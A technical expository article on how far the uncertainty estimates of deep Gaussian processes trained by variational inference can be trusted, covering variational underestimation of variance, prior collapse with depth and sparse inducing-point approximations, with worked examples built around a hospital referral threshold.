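# Deep Gaussian processes trained by variational inference: how far their uncertainty estimates can be trusted

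## Gaussian processes, approximate posteriors and decisions that rest on variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use it to predict an unknown quantity from data and to give each prediction a variance. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes in layers, with the random outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. It is more flexible than a single Gaussian process, but nobody can compute its predictions exactly. Practitioners usually train it with variational inference, an approximation method that alters the variance. Whether this alteration matters depends on how the variance is used.

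A hospital might use a model to estimate how advanced a patient's disease is from test results. It accepts the estimate for most patients but refers a patient to a physician when the variance exceeds a threshold. This rule works only if the variance is larger for patients on whom the model is more likely to be badly wrong. If the hospital set the threshold in advance as a tolerable squared error, the size of the variance matters as well as the ranking. When every variance is four times too small, the hospital may refer almost nobody, even if the model ranks patients perfectly.

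Both properties have to hold for each patient. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result, while developers often report an average. That average can be good even when the model is far too confident about one rare group.

Variance suits the hospital's rule because of what it measures. Suppose that acting on an estimate $a$ when the truth is $z$ costs $(a-z)^2$. The action with the lowest expected cost is then the mean of the predictive distribution, and the expected cost of that action is

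$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[z]-z)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}[z].$$

Capping the variance therefore caps the expected squared error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) bases its account of uncertainty on this kind of argument, but warns that the expectation is taken over the model's own distribution, which is not guaranteed to match reality. A different loss function also calls for a different measure of uncertainty, and the right threshold depends on the harm done by a missed case and by a needless referral.

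### From a kernel to a variance

Formally, a Gaussian process is a family of random variables $f(x)$, one for each possible input $x$, such that any finite handful of them is jointly Gaussian. Two functions determine it. The mean function gives the expected value of $f(x)$ before any data arrive, and modellers often set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and so decides how much an observation at one input reveals about the function at another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

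$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of the function at any single input. The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values at them can differ much.

Now suppose there are $n$ observations $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, which is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at $x_*$ are

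$$\mu(x_*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for how much the observations reduce uncertainty about $f(x_*)$.

A single observation illustrates the formulas. Suppose the kernel variance and the lengthscale are 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and we observe $y=1$ at $x=0$. The matrix is then the single number 1.01, and the variance is $v(x)=1-k(x,0)^2/1.01$. At $x=0.5$ the kernel value is $e^{-0.125}\approx0.88$ and its square is 0.779, so the variance is $1-0.771\approx0.23$ and the mean is 0.87. At $x=3$ the kernel value is only 0.011, so the variance is 0.9999 and the mean is near zero. The prediction this far from the data is almost the same as the prior. Garnett writes in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* that an observation whose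 correlation with $f(x)$ is $\rho$ multiplies the prior standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

The variance at $x=0.5$ would still be 0.23 if the observation had been $y=10$ instead of $y=1$. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) note in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes that, in general, when the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on where the observations lie but not on their values. A surprising observation therefore does not widen the error bars around it. The observed values affect the variance only indirectly, when the modeller uses them to choose the lengthscale and other settings, called hyperparameters.

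That choice carries a great deal of weight. Here is the posterior variance for the same single observation under three lengthscales:

| Lengthscale | Variance at x = 0.5 | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

With a referral threshold of 0.5, a patient at $x=1$ sees the physician under a lengthscale of 1 but not under a lengthscale of 3. Every number in the table is an exact posterior variance, but it is exact only for the assumed kernel.

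### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The quantity $v(x_*)$ describes the underlying function. A new measurement $y_*$ carries noise as well, so its predictive variance has two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_*]=\underbrace{v(x_*)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\sigma_n^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function, which more data would reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes, which more data of the same kind would not. In the example, the predictive variance at $x=0.5$ is the sum of the two, 0.23 plus 0.01.

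How much new data reduce the epistemic term depends on where they are taken. A hundred repeated measurements at $x=0$ would determine $f(0)$ almost exactly but lower the variance at $x=0.5$ only from 0.229 to 0.221. One measurement at $x=0.5$ would lower it to below 0.01.

The noise variance here is the same for every input, so the aleatoric term adds the same constant to every patient's total, and the ranking depends only on $v(x_*)$. In models that let the noise variance vary with the input, both terms affect who gets referred.

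Aleatoric uncertainty, as well as epistemic, can justify referring a case to a physician, who may be able to get information the model lacks. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives a similar example from factory inspection. If dust and an impurity look the same from the camera's angle, more labelled images will not help the model, but a person can pick up the part and turn it. A physician can likewise order a test that the model never had as an input. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on the inputs available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted against one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that was irreducible with one feature becomes reducible with both.

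The split has critics, and the Gaussian process formulas illustrate their concern, because the noise variance appears both in the aleatoric term and inside the inverse in the epistemic term. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 in the example increases the epistemic variance at $x=0.5$ from 0.23 to 0.61, although the observation is unchanged. The problem is worse when the noise variance is itself an estimate, as it usually is. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted the other hyperparameters with the lengthscale held at wrong values. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and sharp wiggles in the fitted function accounted for the scatter. With a lengthscale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and almost all of the same scatter counted as noise. The likelihood clearly favoured the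 true settings in that small problem, so a careful modeller would have avoided both mistakes.

In larger models, the separation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to defend. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and concludes that no exact split exists. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use each of the two words for several distinct quantities. The labels are still useful for Gaussian process regression, provided one reads them as conditional on the kernel and noise level.

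### Why exact inference stops being possible

Both posterior formulas contain the inverse of an $n\times n$ matrix. Software normally factorises this matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose (Cholesky decomposition) rather than inverting it. The algorithm works through $n$ columns and at each one updates a remaining block of up to $n^2$ entries, so the work grows as $n^3$ (about $n^3/6$ operations). Doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Once the matrix is factorised, each new variance takes about $n^2/2$ operations.

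Rasmussen and Williams met this limit with 44,484 training examples of a robot arm's movements. One factorisation at that size takes about 15 trillion operations, and the matrix fills 16 gigabytes at standard precision. They instead used an approximation built on 4,096 of the examples. Current hardware can handle a problem of that size, but fitting the hyperparameters repeats the factorisation at every step, and for a million patients the matrix would need 8 terabytes. These demands make it appealing to use a few inducing points in place of the whole training set.

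Exact inference can also be impossible on small datasets. The posterior has a closed form because a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise combine into another Gaussian. This no longer holds when the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis, even with only ten patients, or when Gaussian processes are stacked in layers.

### Variational inference and the evidence lower bound

Write $f$ for the unknown function values and $y$ for the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

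$$p(f\mid y)=\frac{p(f,y)}{p(y)},\qquad p(y)=\int p(f,y)\,df.$$

The numerator is easy to evaluate. The denominator, the evidence, requires an integral over every possible $f$, and outside special cases nobody can do it. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe it, the modeller posits a family of manageable distributions and searches it for the member $q(f)$ closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

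$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(f)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(f)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over draws from $q$. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it changes if $q$ and $p$ swap places.

There seems to be a circularity here, because the distance to the posterior involves the posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule removes it:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(q(f)\,\|\,p(f\mid y))&=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(f)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(f\mid y)]\\&=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(f)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(f,y)]+\log p(y).\end{aligned}$$

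The evidence does not depend on $f$, so it can be moved outside the average. The negative of the computable part is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(f,y)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(f)]$$

Rearranging gives the identity on which the whole method rests:

$$\log p(y)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q(f)\,\|\,p(f\mid y)).$$

The left-hand side is the same for every $q$. Any increase in the ELBO is therefore an equal decrease in the distance to the posterior, and since that distance cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. Splitting $p(f,y)$ into $p(y\mid f)\,p(f)$ turns the objective into the form that people program:

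$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid f)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)).$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. This penalty is the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, which is easy to confuse with the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, the measure of the approximation's error.

The one-observation example can check the identity. The exact posterior for $f(0)$ is Gaussian with mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.0995, and the log evidence is −1.42. Four candidates for $q$ give:

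| Candidate q for f(0) | ELBO | KL to the posterior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior | −1.42 | 0 | −1.42 |
| Right mean, half the standard deviation | −1.74 | 0.32 | −1.42 |
| Right mean, twice the standard deviation | −2.23 | 0.81 | −1.42 |
| The prior | −98.62 | 97.20 | −1.42 |

### Why the approximation tends to be too narrow

In the two middle rows, halving the standard deviation of $q$ gives a divergence of 0.32, and doubling it gives 0.81. The divergence averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, so it is large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Regions that the posterior covers and $q$ leaves out get little or no weight, because draws from $q$ rarely fall there. This asymmetry matters only when the family does not contain the exact posterior, since otherwise the optimum is exact.

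Variational families most often leave out correlation. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the family allows only independent Gaussians, the best $q$ gives the $k$-th unknown the variance $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}$, as *Beyond prediction* (2015) sets out. This variance never exceeds the true one and equals it only when the unknown is uncorrelated with all the others. For two unknowns with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, it is $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so an interval meant to hold 95% of either unknown's posterior would hold about 61% of it.

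Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that when the true covariance matrix is not diagonal, an approximation with independent components can match at most one of three things: the individual variances, the individual precisions (the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$), or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ between Gaussians matches the precisions. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead matches the variances, which is why *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) calls it the ideal objective for estimating variances. But $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is an average over the posterior $p$, and nobody can compute that posterior.

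The hospital can't correct for this just by lowering its threshold, because how much each variance shrinks depends on the correlations. An unknown with true variance 1 and the correlation above gets an approximate variance of 0.19, while an uncorrelated one with true variance 0.5 keeps its 0.5, so their order reverses. And although the approximation is too narrow for individual unknowns, it can be too wide for predictions that combine them. The sum of the two correlated unknowns has a true variance of 3.8 and an approximate variance of 0.38. Their difference also has an approximate variance of 0.38, but its true variance is only 0.2.

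A posterior with several separate peaks, or modes, brings out a second failure. Let the posterior be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, as might happen when two quite different functions explain the data equally well. Its variance is 26. If $q$ has to be a single Gaussian, it can sit on one peak or stretch over both:

| Approximation | Its variance | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
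|---|---|---|---|
| Covers one peak | 1 | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Stretches over both | 26 | 3.71 | 0.94 |

Variational inference selects the first row because the broad candidate puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none. The reported variance is then 26 times too small. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) describes the same tendency to fit a single mode, as well as difficulty with heavy-tailed posteriors.

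Covering only one mode is sometimes harmless. Blei and colleagues give the example of mixture models, where swapping the labels of two clusters creates a second mode with the same meaning, so one mode is enough to predict new observations. Covering only one mode does harm when the modes imply different predictions for the same patient. Which mode the optimiser finds can depend on where it starts. When Blei and colleagues fitted a mixture model from ten random starting points, each run ended at a different ELBO. Refitting from several starting points and comparing the predictions is a simple way to check whether a small variance comes from the data or from the choice of starting point.

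## Specifying the model: Gaussian processes stacked in layers

A kernel with one lengthscale assumes that the function is equally smooth everywhere. That may not suit the hospital's problem, since a disease estimate could change quickly with low readings of a blood test and hardly at all with high ones. Stacking Gaussian processes lets the smoothness vary. Damianou and Lawrence (2012) introduced and named this construction in *Deep Gaussian Processes*.

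### Layers, units and the joint density

Each layer contains several independent Gaussian processes, called units, which all receive the same inputs. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, the model turns the test results $x_i$ of patient $i$ into $m$ hidden numbers, and turns those into the outcome:

$$h_{iq}=f_q(x_i)+\eta_{iq}\quad(q=1,\dots,m),\qquad y_i=g(h_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

The functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and $g$ are draws from Gaussian processes, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are Gaussian noise. Nobody observes the hidden numbers. Damianou and Lawrence concentrated on the case where the first inputs are unknown as well. For prediction from known inputs, the usual notation comes from Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*. They drop $\eta$ as a separate variable and add its variance to the kernel instead. Let $F^l$ be the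 matrix of layer $l$'s values, with one row per patient and one column per unit, and let $F^0=X$. The joint density for $L$ layers is then

$$p(Y,F^1,\dots,F^L\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid f_i^L)\;\prod_{l=1}^L p(F^l\mid F^{l-1}).$$

Each factor $p(F^l\mid F^{l-1})$ is a product of Gaussians, one per unit, whose covariance matrix holds the kernel values between the rows of $F^{l-1}$.

Although every layer is Gaussian given the layer before it, the whole stack is not. The hidden values sit inside a kernel matrix, and the density contains that matrix's inverse and determinant. For one hidden layer $H$ and Gaussian noise, the evidence is

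$$p(y\mid X)=\int \mathcal N\big(y\mid 0,\;K(H,H)+\sigma_n^2I\big)\,p(H\mid X)\,dH.$$

This integral is over $nm$ numbers (20 for ten patients and two units) and has no closed form, so the posterior has none either. The posterior also has several modes. If the means are zero and the kernel depends only on distance, flipping the sign of every value in a hidden unit leaves the density unchanged. The modes related by these flips are harmless, like swapped cluster labels in a mixture model, but other modes may not be.

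### What a second layer adds

Suppose for a moment that a single hidden function $f$ is known. For two nearby inputs, $f(x)-f(x')\approx f'(x)(x-x')$, and a squared-exponential kernel in the second layer gives the outputs the covariance

$$\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{f'(x)^2(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The effective lengthscale at $x$ is $\ell/|f'(x)|$, where $f$ is the hidden function. With $\ell=1$, it is 1/3 where $f$ has slope 3, and 5 where the slope is 0.2. Under the model, the output therefore tends to change quickly in the first region and slowly in the second, and the error bars widen at different rates as a patient moves away from the data. *Training Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Expectation Propagation and Probabilistic Backpropagation* (Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2015) reported that its training method automatically learned useful stretching and compression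 of the inputs.

Stacking also has theoretical support. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that when the true function is a composition, the posterior of a deep model can concentrate on it faster as data accumulate. In an early experiment on 150 examples of digits, Damianou and Lawrence found that the evidence lower bound was highest for five layers, the deepest model they tried. This comparison is only suggestive, because the bound can also be higher when a model's approximation is tighter.

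### What depth does to the prior

This flexibility has a drawback, which a small calculation shows. Suppose all means are zero, all kernel variances and lengthscales are 1, and each layer has one unit, with no noise between layers. If two inputs are so far apart that the kernel between them is zero, their outputs in a single-layer model have correlation 0.

In a two-layer model, the hidden values at the two inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so their difference $d$ is Gaussian with variance 2. Given $d$, the outputs have covariance $e^{-d^2/2}$. Averaging over $d$ gives

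$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-d^2/2}\big]=\int\frac{e^{-d^2/4}}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2}\,\mathrm dd=\frac1{\sqrt{1+2}}\approx0.58.$$

Each output has variance 1, so this covariance is also the correlation. Even two completely dissimilar inputs have strongly correlated outputs, because the hidden function may well map both to similar values.

A third layer needs one more step. The difference that enters it is Gaussian only when the first layer is given, and its variance is then $s=2(1-e^{-d^2/2})$. For a Gaussian difference with variance $s$, the same integral gives $(1+s)^{-1/2}$. Writing $d=\sqrt2\,g$ with $g$ standard Gaussian, the correlation is

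$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(3-2e^{-g^2}\big)^{-1/2}\Big]\approx0.78.$$

A quicker approximation replaces $s$ with its average, 0.85, and gives 0.74, which is a lower bound because $(1+s)^{-1/2}$ is convex in $s$. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (Tong and Choi, 2020) uses the same approximation to track the distance between outputs through many layers.

The correlation carries over to the variance. Return to the single observation $y=1$ at $x=0$, with noise variance 0.01, and predict at an input arbitrarily far away. The exact posterior is available here, because the observation has the same prior distribution whatever the hidden values are, and so reveals nothing about them. If $c$ is the covariance between the two outputs given the hidden layers, the posterior variance is

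$$1-\frac{\mathbb E[c^2]}{1.01}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)\,y^2}{1.01^2}.$$

| Layers | Prior correlation | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

With a referral threshold of 0.5, the single-layer model refers this patient to a physician and the three-layer model does not, although the patient resembles nobody in the data. This happens before any approximation is made, because the three-layer prior loses part of the distance between the patient and the data. A trained model will give different numbers, since more observations also inform the hidden layers and training changes the hyperparameters.

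The last term of the formula makes the two-layer model's variance depend on the observed values, unlike the variance of a single Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters. At the distant input, the variance is 0.56 if the observation is $y=0$ and 1.56 if it is $y=3$.

### How the prior degenerates

By the chain rule, the derivative of a stack with one unit per layer is the product of its layers' derivatives. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014) showed in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* that as layers are added, this product becomes tiny almost everywhere, with rare large jumps. This happens even if the kernel keeps the product's average size constant, which requires $\sigma_f^2/\ell^2=\pi/2$. In one of their prior draws, the ten-layer function stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 over inputs from −4 to 4. They also point out that once a layer maps two regions to the same value, no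 later layer can separate them.

Stacks with several units per layer can lose information without becoming flat. In simulations with five units per layer, Duvenaud and colleagues found that by six layers the output usually responded to only one direction of change in the input. For the hospital, such a model would react locally to one combination of test results and ignore the others. The effect was slight when layers had more than 100 units, even in stacks hundreds of layers deep.

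Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2017), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, proved a sufficient condition for this flattening. For zero means and a squared-exponential kernel, the stack converges to a constant function with probability one if $\sigma_f^2<\ell^2/m$. Their proof bounds the average squared difference between two outputs, which each layer multiplies by at most $m\sigma_f^2/\ell^2$. In the unit example this bound is exactly 1, so the theorem does not determine whether the stack flattens.

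Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?*, settled it by following the typical difference instead of the average. When two outputs are already close, the next layer multiplies their squared difference by $\sigma_f^2/\ell^2$ times a random factor, the sum of $m$ squared standard Gaussians. With one unit and unit settings, this multiplier averages 1, but its geometric mean is only 0.28. Rare large values prop up the average while almost every stack flattens. The exact critical lengthscale is

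$$\ell_c=\sqrt2\,\sigma_f\,e^{\psi(m/2)/2},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Lengthscales above $\ell_c$ lead to constant functions. The setting that keeps the average derivative constant has $\ell\approx0.80\,\sigma_f$, well above the one-unit threshold of $0.53\,\sigma_f$, so it collapses too.

Width changes these figures considerably. The table keeps the unit variances and lengthscales:

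| Units per hidden layer | Correlation of distant inputs, 2 layers | Same, 3 layers | Correlation of inputs 1 apart, 2 layers | Critical lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 2.01 |

At a lengthscale of 1, using two units per layer instead of one therefore prevents the stack from collapsing with depth. But wider layers also make the function rougher. Inputs a distance of 1 apart have correlation 0.61 in a single layer and 0.23 in a two-layer model with five hidden units, so the model learns less from similar patients unless the lengthscale grows with the width. Very wide layers also reduce the benefit of stacking. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the difference between deep and ordinary Gaussian processes to the narrow hidden layers that people typically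 use.

Even when the prior avoids collapse, it does not preserve distances between inputs. Kozdoba and Mannor proved that, below the critical lengthscale, the difference between two outputs converges to the same distribution for every pair of distinct inputs as layers are added. In a very deep model, the prior on that difference is therefore nearly the same for two almost identical patients as for two very different ones.

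### Keeping the input in view

One remedy, suggested by Radford Neal and adopted by Duvenaud and colleagues, is to feed the original input to every layer alongside the previous layer's output. The squared-exponential kernel then contains the factor $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$ at every depth, so no layer can make two outputs more correlated than a single-layer model would. The correlation of 0.78 for distant inputs drops to 0. In simulations by Duvenaud and colleagues, the outputs of 50-layer stacks still varied along several input directions.

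Dunlop and colleagues found that with this connection their upper bound on the difference no longer shrinks to zero, which makes it plausible that the connection prevents collapse but doesn't prove it. Perlino and colleagues proved it. Their theorem implies that, for inputs one lengthscale apart in the unit example, the outputs differ by more than 0.5 in at least 57% of layers in the long run. This protection depends on the kernel, however. Damianou and Lawrence gave each input dimension of a layer its own weight, which training can drive to zero. If the weight on an original input reaches zero, distance along that input no longer affects the kernel.

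Salimbeni and Deisenroth chose a different remedy. They replaced the zero mean of each inner layer with a linear function,

$$m(F^{l-1})=F^{l-1}W,$$

so that a layer passes its input on and the Gaussian process adds a random deviation. $W$ is the identity matrix if the layer has as many units as inputs. If it has fewer, $W$ projects onto the directions in which the data vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. The last layer keeps its zero mean.

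With one unit and an identity mean, the two-layer correlation at a large distance $\Delta$ is approximately $e^{-\Delta^2/6}/\sqrt3$. It is 0.13 at a distance of 3, compared with 0.58 under a zero mean, and below 0.01 at a distance of 5. *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) plots sampled covariance matrices in which nearly all inputs are highly correlated in deep zero-mean stacks but not in stacks with linear means. A PCA mean restores distance only along the directions it keeps, which can make inputs that differ in other directions harder to recognize as unfamiliar.

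A third approach leaves the means at zero and restricts the hyperparameters. Tong and Choi trained zero-mean models with 30 units per layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Without restrictions, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. Keeping the lengthscales short relative to the kernel variance raised it to at most 91.21%, still below the 98.06% that Salimbeni and Deisenroth had reported with linear means. A degenerate prior may not fully explain such gaps. In *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*, Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026) attribute the benefit of linear means to easier optimisation at the start of training.

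### The choices to record

To interpret the variance, a reader needs to know the model's depth, width, kernel, mean function and likelihood, some of which may have been set by software defaults. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues note that inner layers typically have as many units as there are inputs, and that current libraries use the linear mean by default, even in two-layer models. The builder should record all five as deliberate choices, along with the resulting prior correlation between distant inputs, which can be estimated with a few lines of simulation code.

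The kernel entry should give the family as well as the lengthscales and variances. Tong and Choi found that the rational quadratic, cosine and periodic kernels can collapse much as the squared exponential does. They found no collapse in their analysis of the spectral mixture kernel, which in its simplest form is the product of a squared exponential and a cosine.

The kernel entry should also state whether there is noise between layers. For a new patient, this noise is independent of everyone else's, so more data would not reduce it, and it is aleatoric uncertainty. But in Salimbeni and Deisenroth's notation, the noise is included in the kernel and so becomes part of the variance of the last layer's function. Labelling this variance "epistemic" would overstate how much further data could help.

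The likelihood $p(y_i\mid f_i^L)$ fixes the remaining noise. For a continuous outcome it is often Gaussian with one variance for all patients, and for a yes-or-no diagnosis it is a probability computed from the last layer's value. In the Gaussian case, the predictive variance for a new patient with last hidden values $h_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_*]=\mathbb E\big[v(h_*)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[\mu(h_*)\big]+\sigma_n^2,$$

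where $\mu$ and $v$ are the last layer's posterior mean and variance, both taken given the hidden layers. The middle term is new compared with a single Gaussian process. It measures how much the prediction moves as the hidden values vary, and it vanishes if an approximation makes the hidden layers deterministic.

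## Choosing inducing points, and what they do to the variance

Exact inference on a million patients requires too much computation even for one layer, and a deep Gaussian process has several. Inducing points make the calculation feasible, but they change the variance. The effect is easiest to see in a single layer, where the exact answer is available for comparison.

### The approximate posterior

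The modeller picks $M$ inputs $z_1,\dots,z_M$, called inducing inputs, with $M$ much smaller than the number of patients $n$. They need not coincide with any patient. Let $u$ be the vector of function values at these inputs. In 2009 Titsias proposed the approximation on which most later work rests, and Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, restates it as

$$q(f,u)=p(f\mid u)\,q(u),\qquad q(u)=\mathcal N(\bar u,S).$$

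Training adjusts the mean $\bar u$ and the covariance $S$. The other factor, $p(f\mid u)$, is the prior's conditional distribution for the rest of the function, so the data can inform the model only through the $M$ inducing values. The prior contains the same factor, which therefore cancels in the KL term and leaves a divergence between two $M$-dimensional Gaussians.

Let $K_u$ be the matrix of kernel values between the inducing inputs, $k_u(x)$ the vector of kernel values between them and $x$, and $w(x)=K_u^{-1}k_u(x)$. The approximate mean at $x$ is $w(x)^\top\bar u$, and the variance is

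$$v_q(x)=\underbrace{k(x,x)-k_u(x)^\top K_u^{-1}k_u(x)}_{r(x)}+\underbrace{w(x)^\top S\,w(x)}_{\text{learned part}}.$$

The term $r(x)$ is the variance that would remain if $u$ were known exactly. It is zero at an inducing input and rises to the prior variance far from all of them. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the inducing inputs lie, not on the outcomes. The learned part comes from the remaining uncertainty about $u$. Before any learning, $S=K_u$ and the two parts add up to the prior variance. Even if $S$ shrinks to zero, the variance cannot fall below $r(x)$, however many patients the hospital has seen at $x$.

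With Gaussian noise, the best $\bar u$ and $S$ have closed forms that take on the order of $nM^2$ operations. In 2013 Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence treated them as free parameters instead, so that training could use small random batches of patients. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels*, write out the resulting bound, which simplifies to

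$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\log\mathcal N\big(y_i\mid w(x_i)^\top\bar u,\sigma_n^2\big)-\frac{v_q(x_i)}{2\sigma_n^2}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)).$$

Because this is a sum over patients, a rescaled random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, and each step takes on the order of $M^3$ operations whatever the size of the dataset. But the quality of $S$ depends on the optimisation, so if training stops early, the variance reflects incomplete training as well as the choice of inducing points.

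### Moving the inducing point in the one-observation example

Return to the single observation $y=1$ at $x=0$, with kernel variance and lengthscale 1 and noise variance 0.01. Put one inducing point at $x=0$. The best $S$ is then $1/101$, and

$$v_q(x)=1-k(x,0)^2+\frac{k(x,0)^2}{101}=1-\frac{k(x,0)^2}{1.01},$$

which is the exact variance at every input.

Now move the inducing point to $x=1$, where its correlation with $f(0)$ is 0.61. The best $S$ becomes $1/(1+0.61^2/0.01)\approx0.026$, and the variance changes as follows:

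| x | Exact variance | r(x) | Learned part | Sparse variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

With a referral threshold of 0.5, the hospital would now refer a patient at $x=0$, where it has a recorded outcome, and accept the estimate at $x=1$, where it has none. That estimate is also poor, since the approximate mean is 1.61, with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the exact mean is 0.60.

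The error at $x=1$ arises because the best $q(u)$ is computed as if the observation measured $w(0)u$ with noise variance 0.01. The exact posterior also includes the variance of $f(0)$ around $w(0)u$, which is $r(0)=0.63$. For any dataset, the exact posterior for $u$ uses a noise covariance of $\sigma_n^2I$ plus the residual covariance, while the approximation uses $\sigma_n^2I$ alone. With equal hyperparameters and the best $S$, the sparse variance at an inducing input therefore never exceeds the exact variance. Any shortfall is small when there are plenty of data nearby. It also almost disappears when the inducing point is far from all data, because the data then provide almost no information about $u$. At $x=3$ in the example, $S$ would be 0.99.

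The bound drops from −1.42 to −33.36 when the inducing point moves to $x=1$, so an optimiser free to move the point would push it back towards the observation.

### Why too few points inflate the noise

Nearly all of that drop comes from the part of the bound known as the trace term,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i),$$

which is −31.6 in the example. It penalises patients whose function values the inducing points cannot pin down. The noise variance is in the denominator, so a model with too few inducing points can escape much of the penalty by raising its noise estimate.

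Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, identify a second effect in the same direction. With $M$ inducing points, the mean can vary in only $M$ independent ways across the $n$ patients, so any other pattern in the outcomes has to be treated as noise.

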